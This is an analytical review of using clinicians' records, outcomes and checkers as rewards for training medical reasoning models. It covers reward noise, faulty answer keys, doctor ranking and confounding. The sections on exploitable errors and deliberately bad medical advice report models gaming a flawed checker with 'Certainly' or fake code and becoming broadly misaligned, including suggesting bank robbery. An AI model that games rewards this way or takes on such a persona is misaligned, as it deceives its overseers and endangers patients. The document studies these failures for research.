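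A hospital that sends heart patients to cardiologists should meet this condition. An emergency department that assigns patients almost at random does not, because each doctor is about equally likely to see any given case and the expression is close to zero. The proposal's method for finding the best clinicians relies on near-random assignment to compare doctors fairly, but such assignment also prevents the pooled records from favouring the right doctor for each case.

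Learning from one excellent clinician would avoid averaging good doctors with bad ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling can also improve on a single expert whose mistakes are random. But the model would still learn that clinician's fixed habits, with no other doctors' demonstrations to outweigh them.

### When a wrong reward reverses learning

The 80/20 case has a close parallel in the theory of reinforcement learning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what GRPO does when the reward is sometimes wrong. They summarise the reward's quality in one number:

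J = P(reward | right answer) − P(reward | wrong answer)

If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, their simplified theory predicts that it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the reward is, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks showed the predicted reversal as J crossed zero.

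Suppose an answer earns a point if it matches the choice of a randomly selected clinician. In the first group of cases, J is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model learns the right action. In the second group, J is −0.4, and the theory predicts that even a model that was right nine times out of ten before training will end up wrong. J averages 0.24 across all cases, so this failure can't be seen from the average.

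The theory does not account for the fact that a penalty for diverging from a reference model can stop the decline partway. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model may apply what it learns from one type of case to another, with good or bad results.

### What random reward errors do

Experiments broadly support the distinction between random and shared errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited.

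Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for all the answers to a prompt. Reversing the results for 20% of these groups of answers lowered performance by less than one point, although the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

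The model could still learn because reversing a whole group only changes the sign of each answer's advantage A. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

which is smaller than A but still points the right way when q is below one half. Corrupting individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it reduced the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the same share of whole groups was reversed.

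A reward based on a single patient's chart would resemble the milder version in one respect, because GRPO would compare all the sampled answers with the same recorded order. If that order was a mistake, it would distort the rewards for the whole group. But a chart contains the same mistake every time its prompt comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time and deliberately left persistent blind spots out of their experiments.

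Models also differ in how well they tolerate reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. A model from another family collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

### Wrong labels that stay wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier reports that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

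The average damage grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, five algorithms meant to stabilise training or correct for noise did about as well as ordinary GRPO. The wrong answers came from the same model before training, so they often matched mistakes it already tended to make. A clinical reward could have a similar problem if a language model has learned a misconception from medical text and the doctors in the records share it.

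Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of naturally occurring human errors. They took 600 questions from a dataset for translating English into database queries and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. Of the experiments outside medicine, this is probably the closest to training on clinicians' records, because the errors were human, unintended and a fixed part of the data.

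### A clinical benchmark with faulty answers

Calculating medical risk scores is one of the few clinical tasks that can be checked automatically, but the checks are only as accurate as the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, the most widely used public benchmark for this task. It contains 11,100 questions, each asking for one of 55 scores or other calculated values from a patient's notes. To produce the answer key, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and scripts calculated the answers from them.

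The researchers looked for errors in three stages:

1. Five copies of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each of the 1,047 test answers and how the benchmark had reached it. At least four of the five flagged 279 answers (26.6%) as probably wrong.
2. Five copies of the same model then calculated each answer afresh, without seeing the original. They agreed well enough to give a new answer to 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 the notes did not allow an answer at all. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set.
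3. Three physicians calculated the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new answers disagreed most. For most of these, they saw neither answer. The new answers matched the physicians' on 37 questions and the originals on 10.

The physicians therefore confirmed errors that software had flagged and did not search the whole benchmark themselves. Some of the mistakes were crude. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which produced a physiologically impossible value. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one feature twice. In another question, a correction for high blood sugar was applied to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

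Ye and colleagues then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones, and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Original answers | Recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 physician-checked questions, before training | 28% | 28% |
| 50 physician-checked questions, late in training | 38.4% | 51.9% |
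| 887 questions, graded against the recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The model still learned despite the faulty answers, but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement on the physician-checked questions. The 13.5-point gap on those questions overstates the typical effect because the researchers chose questions on which the two sets of answers disagreed. The 8.7-point gap on the larger test may also be too big, because that test used the same source of answers as the better model's training. On three other medical tests, the better model's advantage was about 1 point.

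The late-training figures average many saved versions of just two models, so they are a poor guide to how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated. Only one physician reviewed each question, and physicians can miscalculate too. Still, the design isolates the effect of the answers well, and the result is strong evidence that plausible-looking medical labels can mislead reinforcement learning.

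A language model and its scripts made these errors, but some resemble errors that clinicians share. The faulty coma script would misgrade every patient the mistake applied to, just as left-digit bias skews care according to whether patients are just under or just over a certain age.

The same faulty answer key also distorted tests of finished models. Ye and colleagues graded four leading models against both the original and the corrected answers, and the models' accuracy was 16 to 23 points lower against the original ones. A hospital that tested a reasoning model by its agreement with recorded orders could likewise mark the model down for avoiding the doctors' errors.

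### Errors that a model can exploit

Shared errors become more dangerous when a model can earn reward by triggering them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted every correct answer and any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the sums correctly. When the word was "python", it learned to write imitation computer code with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

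Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the rewarded behaviour appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. In an LCBM, a routine blood count might be like "Certainly". If ordering one earned a high score for almost every patient, a reasoning model could propose it every time, and the reward would no longer separate good answers from bad. A habitual order that delayed urgent treatment would be more like "python".

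Errors in one direction were especially harmful. A checker that accepted answers within a set distance above or below the truth made the model stop improving early. A checker that accepted errors on only one side led to worse results, even though it initially passed fewer wrong answers. Doctors who order extra tests for fear of being sued also err in one direction, so a reward based on their records could be less safe than their overall error rate suggests.

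Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step largely fixed the "Certainly" kind of failure. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit. The clinical equivalent would be a large supply of cases that experts had reviewed in depth, which would be expensive.

A reward can also become less accurate during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a weak language model to grade answers against medical rubrics. Early in training, 39% of the criteria it newly credited did not deserve credit, and this later rose to 65%. A stronger grader showed no such trend. Measuring the reward's accuracy only before training could therefore miss the problem.

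A rising test score doesn't prove that a reward is good. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each.

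Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and so did the MedCalc-Bench experiment. A convincing test of the LCBM reward would compare it with a random reward and use models from several families.

### Deliberately bad medical advice

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

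The copies trained on wrong answers gave malicious or illegal advice on other topics. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and training on correct answers did not cause the problem. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it also became misaligned in many of the domains they tried, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona".

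It is less clear how much bad data it takes. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. For health, finance and law, their graphs show noticeable misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. The quality of the advice also fell most steeply between 75% and 90% wrong answers.

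The paper contradicts itself about smaller shares of wrong answers. Its abstract says that 10–25% wrong answers badly damage performance in the subject, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. A language model graded the answers, on only 100 questions per subject. The 75% figure is therefore a rough guide at best. It also comes from training models to imitate written answers, so a reward for matching clinicians' orders could have a different threshold.

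A simple percentage may also hide differences between examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which individual training examples cause emergent misalignment, whereas earlier work treated whole datasets as good or bad.

### Which kind of error ordinary practice resembles

Ordinary clinical records contain both random errors and errors that many clinicians share. They have little in common with the bad-advice datasets, which consist of thousands of intentionally wrong answers written by a model. Most recorded care is presumably reasonable, and a doctor who orders a needless scan is usually trying to help.

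Wang and colleagues also found that training on natural data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. When training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, further training on 200 harmless examples reversed the effect. Hospital records would supply far more good examples than that. Nobody has tested whether a reward built from clinicians' orders causes emergent misalignment, but it seems more likely to produce a model that behaves normally and repeats the profession's standard mistakes.

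Such a model would pass the usual tests for misalignment, which use questions about how to make quick money or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Finding a shared clinical error requires a test designed for it. To test for left-digit bias, a developer could give the model the same heart-attack case twice, with the patient two weeks away from turning 80 in one version and two weeks past it in the other, and see whether the advice on surgery changes.

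## Identifying the clinicians worth imitating

Under the proposal, the model imitates only the clinicians who get the best results, as a safeguard against bad demonstrations. Identifying them requires a fair comparison between doctors who treat different kinds of patients.

The usual remedy is to adjust for patients' recorded illnesses, but this has limits. *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which advanced adjustment explained less than 10% of the year-to-year variation in spending on Medicare patients. It also cites evidence that people who move to regions with more intensive care collect new diagnoses faster than similar people who stay behind. A doctor who looks hard for illness will therefore have patients who seem sicker on paper, and adjusting for those diagnoses will make the doctor's results look better than they are. *Evaluating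 Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) reports that a major criticism of hospital rankings is that such adjustment may fail.

### Near-random assignment

Doyle, Graves and colleagues avoided the problem by using the way ambulances are assigned to patients. In many American cities, several ambulance companies serve the same streets, and the dispatcher sends whichever is next in rotation or nearest. Each company tends to take patients to certain hospitals. In the district around New York's Bellevue Hospital, fire-department ambulances took 61% of their patients to Bellevue, while private ambulances took 25%. Two neighbours with the same emergency can therefore go to different hospitals by chance.

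The researchers studied 351,701 Medicare patients with conditions too urgent to put off. For each patient, they calculated the average hospital spending on the ambulance company's other patients. This average, the instrument, helps to predict how expensive the patient's own hospital will be, but it should be unrelated to how ill the patient is. In support of this, when the researchers sorted patients into quarters by the instrument, the predicted risk of death within a year was 33.3% in both the lowest quarter and the highest. The actual death rates were 38.0% in the lowest quarter and 36.2% in the highest.

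An ordinary regression linked about $1,800 of extra hospital spending per patient to a fall in mortality of 0.4 percentage points. The instrumental-variable estimate was a fall of 3.7 points, plus or minus about 2.2, so the ordinary regression apparently missed most of the benefit. A comparison of New Yorkers living on opposite sides of ambulance boundaries gave a similar result. Both results apply only to emergency patients whose hospital depended on which ambulance came.

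In an emergency department, the doctor on duty can play the same role as the ambulance. If every patient, including the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, sees whichever doctor is free, each doctor will eventually treat a similar mix of patients, and differences in how those patients fare will reflect differences between the doctors.

### What the comparison assumes

Let I be the information in the patient's record just before a doctor takes the case, J the doctor, and Y_j the outcome the patient would have under doctor j, where higher values are better. Knecht and colleagues need three assumptions.

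*Independence* means that among patients with the same record, who gets which doctor is unrelated to how they would fare:

Y_j ⊥ J | I

*Support* means that every doctor in the comparison sometimes treats patients with that record:

P(J = j | I) > 0

*Exclusion* means that a doctor affects the patient only through recorded actions. If Y_jπ is the outcome when doctor j is in charge and policy π determines the actions, then

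Y_jπ = Y_π

Independence and support are enough to rank the doctors, because together they give

E[Y_j | I] = E[Y | J = j, I]

The left side is the average outcome if doctor j treated everyone with record I. The right side is the average outcome of the patients j actually treated, which a researcher can estimate from the data, given enough patients. Exclusion is necessary only when a model replaces the doctor.

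This approach has an advantage over estimating each treatment's effect from records. Doctors can act on information missing from the record without biasing the ranking, because the approach compares whole groups of patients rather than treated patients with untreated ones. Only the assignment of doctors to patients has to be free of hidden influences.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm has four steps: train the general LCBM, fine-tune a copy for each clinician, estimate which clinician would do best for each kind of record, and use that clinician's copy for new patients with that kind of record. The fine-tuning data should include cases the general model has not seen.

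The simplest way to find the best clinician is to train a model Q(j, I) that predicts the outcome from the doctor and the record, then pick the doctor with the highest prediction. If Q is wrong, the choice may be wrong too. A safer method takes a rule d, which names a doctor for each record, and estimates how patients would fare under it:

value of d = average of { Q(d(I), I) + [J = d(I)] × (Y − Q(J, I)) ÷ g(J | I) }

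The square bracket is 1 if the patient saw the doctor the rule names and 0 otherwise, and g is the probability of seeing that doctor. The second term uses patients who saw the named doctor to correct the prediction. With enough data, the estimate is right if either Q or g is right. This method suits an emergency department with a strict rota, where g may be easy to work out.

The correction can be very noisy. Suppose 100 doctors share 20,000 patients at random, so g is 0.01. One patient had a 95% predicted chance of survival, saw the named doctor and died. That patient's correction is −0.95 ÷ 0.01, or −95, which lowers the estimated survival rate under the rule by almost half a percentage point.

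The guarantee is that following the best doctor's policy gives the same expected outcome as sending the patient to that doctor:

E[Y_d*] = E[Y_π*]

where d* assigns each patient to the best doctor and π* is that doctor's policy. The proof is short. Sending a patient to doctor j means that j's own policy π_j determines the actions, so E[Y_j] = E[Y_jπ_j]. By exclusion, who carries out the actions doesn't matter, so this equals E[Y_π_j]. Nobody has to work out the best sequence of tests and treatments from scratch, because a skilled doctor has already found a good one.

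### How well an emergency department fits

Emergency departments rarely assign patients to doctors at random. A charge nurse may give the most worrying patients to the most experienced doctor. Suppose 10% of gravely ill patients and 2% of the others die under most doctors, and the department's best doctor, a senior one, cuts both risks by a fifth. If 60% of the senior doctor's patients are gravely ill, compared with 40% of everyone else's, then 5.4% of the senior doctor's patients die, compared with 5.2% of the colleagues', and the best doctor looks slightly worse than average.

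A nurse may send sicker patients to certain doctors. Adjustment can correct for this if the nurse's reason is on record, for example as an urgency score, but not if the nurse just thought the patient looked grey. Researchers can check whether each doctor's patients had similar predicted risks, as Doyle, Graves and colleagues did for ambulances, but this check covers only recorded information. The comparison must also account for shifts, because a doctor who works nights sees different patients from one who works mornings.

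When a team treats a patient, it is unclear whose policy the records contain. *Types and Timing of Teaching During Clinical Shifts* describes a teaching hospital where senior emergency doctors spent 32% of their time on direct patient care and a median of 5.8 minutes in each new patient's room. They worked with trainees and physician assistants, who would have made some of the decisions. On hospital wards, American rules require internal-medicine trainees to write all the orders for their patients, but *Residents or Consultants* (Parajuli, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a general perception that consultants and others write many of them.

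If trainees rotate among senior doctors at random, their influence on the ranking will partly average out. But it will remain in the demonstrations, so a model that imitates the best senior doctor will also partly imitate the trainees who were working with that doctor. Knecht and colleagues accept that having one doctor in charge throughout is unlikely in many settings, including emergency visits, and say they are working on the problem.

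Their causal model also assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's. But a doctor who spends 40 minutes with every patient may get excellent results while people in the waiting room get worse. Those results would raise the doctor's ranking, and the harm to waiting patients could lower the rankings of colleagues.

The exclusion assumption is the hardest to defend. Currie and MacLeod (2018) show that doctors differ in how well they perform procedures and how well they diagnose. Only diagnosis shows up in the choice of orders. Two doctors may both order a breathing tube, but only one may place it at the first attempt. Knecht and colleagues also mention the quality of a doctor's relationship with patients, which no order captures. A patient who trusts the doctor may mention chest pain they would otherwise have kept quiet about.

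If the exclusion assumption fails, the method can choose a bad policy as well as overrate a good one. Suppose Dr A's orders cause one more death per 100 patients than the department's average, but A's manual skill prevents three. Dr B has average manual skill and gives orders that prevent one death per 100. The method ranks A above B, but a model that copied A's orders would increase deaths if other staff carried them out. Doyle, Graves and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because ambulance crews also treat patients. They could adjust for it because ambulance bills listed drips, the level of life support and the distance driven, whereas hospital bills don't record a doctor's manual skill.

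Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often from chest X-rays also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, more diagnoses would have meant fewer misses, so they must also have differed in how well they read the images. Studies that use the radiologist as an instrument for the effect of a diagnosis usually assume that a more cautious radiologist catches everything a less cautious one does, so this finding is a serious problem for them. Ranking radiologists by their patients' overall outcomes avoids that assumption. But a model without the images could learn only how often the best radiologist diagnoses pneumonia, not which patients that radiologist would diagnose with it.

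### A good policy can contain useless actions

Even if every assumption holds, the method identifies the effect of a doctor's whole policy, not of any single action. That is enough for a hospital trying to hire the best doctor, but a process reward scores actions one at a time, so its designers need to know which actions save lives.

Suppose the best doctor for patients with a suspected infection differs from colleagues in three ways. The last two columns show the log-probability reward for each action, before and after subtracting the log-probability under the general policy.

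| Action | Best doctor | Other doctors | Effect on risk of death | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic within an hour | 60% | 40% | −5 points | −0.51 | +0.41 |
| Clotting test on arrival | 95% | 30% | None | −0.05 | +1.15 |
| Bladder catheter | 55% | 25% | +1 point | −0.60 | +0.79 |

The doctor is better than the others, with a net mortality reduction of 0.7 points. Giving the antibiotic to an extra 20% of patients cuts mortality by 1 point, and the extra catheters raise it by 0.3. But the useless clotting test earns the highest reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the rewards worse here, because the antibiotic, the only action that saves lives, now earns the least, and the harmful catheter earns almost twice as much.

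The same difficulty arises in real hospitals. Doyle, Graves and colleagues describe earlier studies of heart patients who lived near hospitals that offered cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart. These patients survived more often, but the likely reason was "correlated beneficial care", meaning that those hospitals were also better at other things. A reward based on those hospitals' behaviour would still reward the catheterisation. In *Do High-Cost Hospitals Deliver Better Care?* (2012), an earlier version of the ambulance study, Doyle, Graves and colleagues traced much of the survival benefit to more intensive use of procedures. That narrows the explanation, but it still covers many procedures.

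Researchers can use the doctor as an instrument for a single action, such as early antibiotics, only if doctors affect survival through that action alone. This assumption is false if the same doctors also differ in their scans, fluids and referrals. Knecht and colleagues plan to compare the best doctors' policies with ordinary ones to find the decisions that matter. But with 100 doctors and about 900 possible actions, many explanations will fit the doctors' results equally well. Researchers would need to narrow down these explanations using medical knowledge, or test the leading candidates in trials.

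### Following the policy in part

The guarantee compares complete policies, so a model that agrees with more of the best doctor's steps won't necessarily get closer to that doctor's results. Suppose most doctors keep patients with mild chest pain overnight, and 2.0% come to harm. The best doctor sends them home with a blood test booked for the morning, and 1.5% come to harm. If they were sent home without the test, 3.0% would come to harm. A model that always sends patients home but books the test only half the time agrees with the best doctor on three-quarters of the steps, but 2.25% of its patients come to harm, more than the 2.0% under most doctors.

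A process reward would not reliably prevent this. The model would get credit for the discharge whether or not the test followed, and would lose one step's reward for the missing test. Once the model departs from the policy, it also creates histories that the best doctor rarely or never produced, such as a patient at home with no test booked, so the fine-tuned copy has few or no examples of what that doctor would do next.

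The guarantee also doesn't hold when the doctor used information that the record omits, as happened with the 1,000 patients with identical records. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much missing information can matter. In its experiment with professional radiologists, contextual information improved their performance on average, while predictions from an AI system did not.

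Currie and MacLeod found that doctors whose decisions respond more to patients' medical conditions produce better health outcomes. This helps the proposal if those conditions are on record, because a model trained on the best doctors' orders would learn what to respond to. But the best doctors will again be the hardest to copy if the conditions are visible only at the bedside.

A policy may also work only where the doctor practised. Doyle, Graves and colleagues discuss a theory in which hospitals that specialise in intensive treatment get better at it with practice. A model that learned its policy from such a hospital might recommend an operation that surgeons elsewhere perform less well. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that using a policy to support decisions would also require assuming that it carries over to other times and places.

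### When the best doctor is just lucky

Suppose 100 doctors are equally good, each treats 200 patients, and every patient has a 5% risk of death. The standard error of a doctor's death rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 0.0154

or about 1.5 percentage points. The luckiest of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below the average, at roughly 1%. (That uses a bell curve. Counting whole deaths gives about three in 200 patients, or 1.5%.) The unluckiest will lose about 9%. A hospital could easily conclude that its best doctor was six times as safe as its worst, and train a model on 200 cases that were no better than anyone else's.

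The proposal makes this harder because it requires finding the best doctor for each type of patient. If each doctor's 200 patients fall into ten equal types, each doctor has 20 of each type. The chance of losing none of the 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 36 doctors would tie for first place.

Cutting the standard error to half a point would take about 1,900 patients per doctor. Senior doctors in the teaching hospital saw a median of 2.9 patients an hour, so one of them could reach that number in about 655 hours, but only if every patient had the relevant condition. Knecht and colleagues suggest leaving out doctors with too few suitable patients or grouping doctors into types. Grouping gives steadier estimates, but the model then learns the group's average habits, which may be less exceptional than those of its best member.

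*Shrinkage* is a way to avoid taking extreme results at face value. It pulls each doctor's rate towards the overall average:

adjusted rate = average + w × (observed rate − average), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the doctors' true death rates. Researchers can estimate τ² by taking the observed variance in death rates and subtracting the variance expected from chance. If the doctors are all equally good, τ is zero and every adjusted rate is 5%. If τ is 1 percentage point, w is about 0.3 for a doctor with 200 patients, and an observed rate of 1.5% becomes about 4%.

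Shrinkage can change the order of doctors who have treated different numbers of patients. With τ still at 1 point, a doctor who has lost none of 20 patients gets an adjusted rate of 4.8%, which is worse than the 3.8% for a doctor who has lost 3.5% of 2,000. The order stays the same when every doctor has the same number of patients and the same average to shrink towards.

*Sample splitting* uses some patients to choose the doctor and others to measure how good the choice was. In the example with equal doctors, whoever comes first on one half of the patients will average 5% on the other half, which shows that the first-place result was luck. Knecht and colleagues build sample splitting into their estimates. Each half has only 100 patients per doctor, so the standard error rises to 2.2 points. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the results.

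Neither technique corrects for unfair assignment of patients. A doctor who always gets the easier patients will look good in both halves of the data, and once there are enough cases, shrinkage will barely reduce that advantage.

Imperfect selection can still be worthwhile if doctors really differ. If τ is 1 point and each doctor has 200 patients, the apparent best of 100 doctors will on average have a true death rate about 1.4 points below the mean, while the real best will be about 2.5 points below. Copying the apparent top ten would reduce that advantage to about 1 point, but it would supply ten times as many demonstrations and dilute each doctor's personal habits.

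### Selected clinicians against the crowd

Jonathan Chen's group at Stanford tested a similar choice in 2018, using hospital admissions from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, the group compared patients' actual 30-day mortality with their expected mortality, then placed 397 clinicians in a low-mortality group and 110 in a high-mortality group. After matching patients on their characteristics, the researchers trained algorithms to recommend orders, using 1,046 patients from each of these two groups and 5,230 from clinicians across all mortality levels.

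They tested the recommendations for six common admission diagnoses against two standards: clinical guidelines, and what clinicians had ordered for patients who did better than expected. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a list ranks an order that meets the standard above one that doesn't.

| Source of the recommendations | Guidelines, range across diagnoses | Patients who did better than expected, average |
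|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Order lists written by hospital staff | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Learning from everyone worked at least as well as learning from the selected clinicians, by both standards. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, since a select group may offer better examples but fewer of them.

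The crowd had five times as many patients, so the experiment can't separate the quality of the clinicians from the quantity of data. It also selected clinicians by risk-adjusted mortality rather than near-random assignment, so some of the low-mortality group may have had easier patients or good luck. Guidelines are also an awkward standard for the proposal, which aims to capture what they leave out, because an expert who departed from them for good reasons would score badly. Using patients who did better than expected partly answers that objection, but, as with CLR-voyance's filter, a good result doesn't show that the orders caused it.

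Even so, the study gives direct reason not to assume that a model trained on fewer, better doctors will recommend better orders. Knecht and colleagues' design should reduce the trade-off, because each copy starts from a model trained on everyone before being fine-tuned towards one doctor. A fairer test would give each group the same number of patients, choose the doctors through near-random assignment, and compare the fine-tuned copies with the general model they started from.

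## Rewards from outcomes, guidelines and simulated patients

A model trained to copy better clinicians is still rewarded for matching their orders. A developer could instead reward good results for patients, agreement with written guidelines, or good performance with simulated patients. None of these rewards depends directly on what doctors usually do, but each has its own problems.

### Rewarding what happens to the patient

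A patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment they received. If GRPO samples four plans for the woman with the inflamed gallbladder and one of them matches what her doctor did, her recovery gives no direct evidence about the other three. To score those three, developers have to estimate how she would have fared under treatments she didn't receive, which brings back the problem of confounding.

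The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician of 2018. It learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, present it as showing that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from such data. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the system advised less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and patients whose doses were closest to its advice survived most often. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* takes this as a sign that such systems far surpass a lifetime of clinical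 experience.

Confounding by indication could produce that survival pattern even if the dose made no difference. If doctors departed from the advised dose mainly when patients looked worse, those patients would die more often because they were sicker. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a sepsis review from June 2026, still calls for attention to causal factors and prospective evaluation before hospitals use such systems.

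### An apparent gain in stroke care

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) examined an apparent gain over doctors that disappeared on further analysis. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chose among six options for clot-preventing drugs and statins soon after admission and again at discharge.

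The outcome was disability after three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A typical reward for this kind of work is

reward = −(disability score ÷ 6) − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

The full version also included early changes in stroke severity, but about 80% of records lacked that measurement. Rhee estimated each policy's value with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. The table shows the estimated gain over the doctors under different rewards.

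| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Disability at three months, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus the level predicted at admission | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, each minus its predicted level | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
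| Disability at one year, minus the level predicted at admission | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The gains were small to begin with. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. But a reader could easily have concluded from a p-value of 0.0002 that the policy was better than the doctors.

A disability score depends on both how ill the patient was on arrival and how well the treatment worked. Suppose a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends up with 1, while a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and ends up with 3. Ignoring the extra terms, their rewards are −0.17 and −0.50. The first patient's treatment gets the higher reward, though only the second patient did better than predicted. Subtracting the predicted scores changes the rewards to 0 and +0.17.

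Rhee made these predictions with a model that used 743 facts about each patient and no treatment variables. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. The subtraction changed the reward's correlation with severity at admission from −0.517 to −0.052.

Confounding can make a bad policy look better than the doctors' decisions. For the 1,000 patients with identical records, an evaluation based on raw death rates would predict 46 deaths if nobody were treated, 73 fewer than under the doctors, but 172 would actually die.

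### What the correction can and cannot do

Rhee describes the subtraction as a diagnostic stress test, not a causal remedy. It can remove only the severity documented in the record. The 1,000 patients would all have the same predicted outcome, so subtracting it would not change the false gain of 73 lives.

The subtraction takes the same amount off a patient's score whatever treatment the policy chooses, so under a perfect evaluation it would not change the difference between two policies, just as reward shaping does not. The fall in the stroke results therefore suggests that the original estimate contained errors linked to prognosis. One possible source is that the policy used only 421 facts about each patient, so the prediction model could account for differences that the evaluation had missed.

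Part of the fall may have other causes, because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward and the corrected rewards also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery. When Rhee subtracted the prediction from disability but kept the raw penalty for early deterioration, the estimate was −0.0065, significantly worse than the doctors. The estimate is poor evidence of a gain because its sign depends on how the reward is defined.

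The correction may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27%, and allowing for that would raise +0.0033 to only about +0.0045. But over 90% of the patients received a statin, so there were few comparable patients who did not. The study is therefore good evidence that this policy would not be a substantial improvement, but much weaker evidence that the doctors' choices were already the best available.

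The E-value, a common check on confounding, would not have caught the problem. It estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The gain of +0.0101 had a very high E-value, 18.37, but the measure does not account for severity that enters through the reward itself.

Trying more algorithms does not replace checking the reward. Rhee tested five families of algorithm on an earlier version of the data with the same reward, and none showed a gain. Rhee also tested 14 reward designs, but not every combination, and tried only one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, with the corrected rewards.

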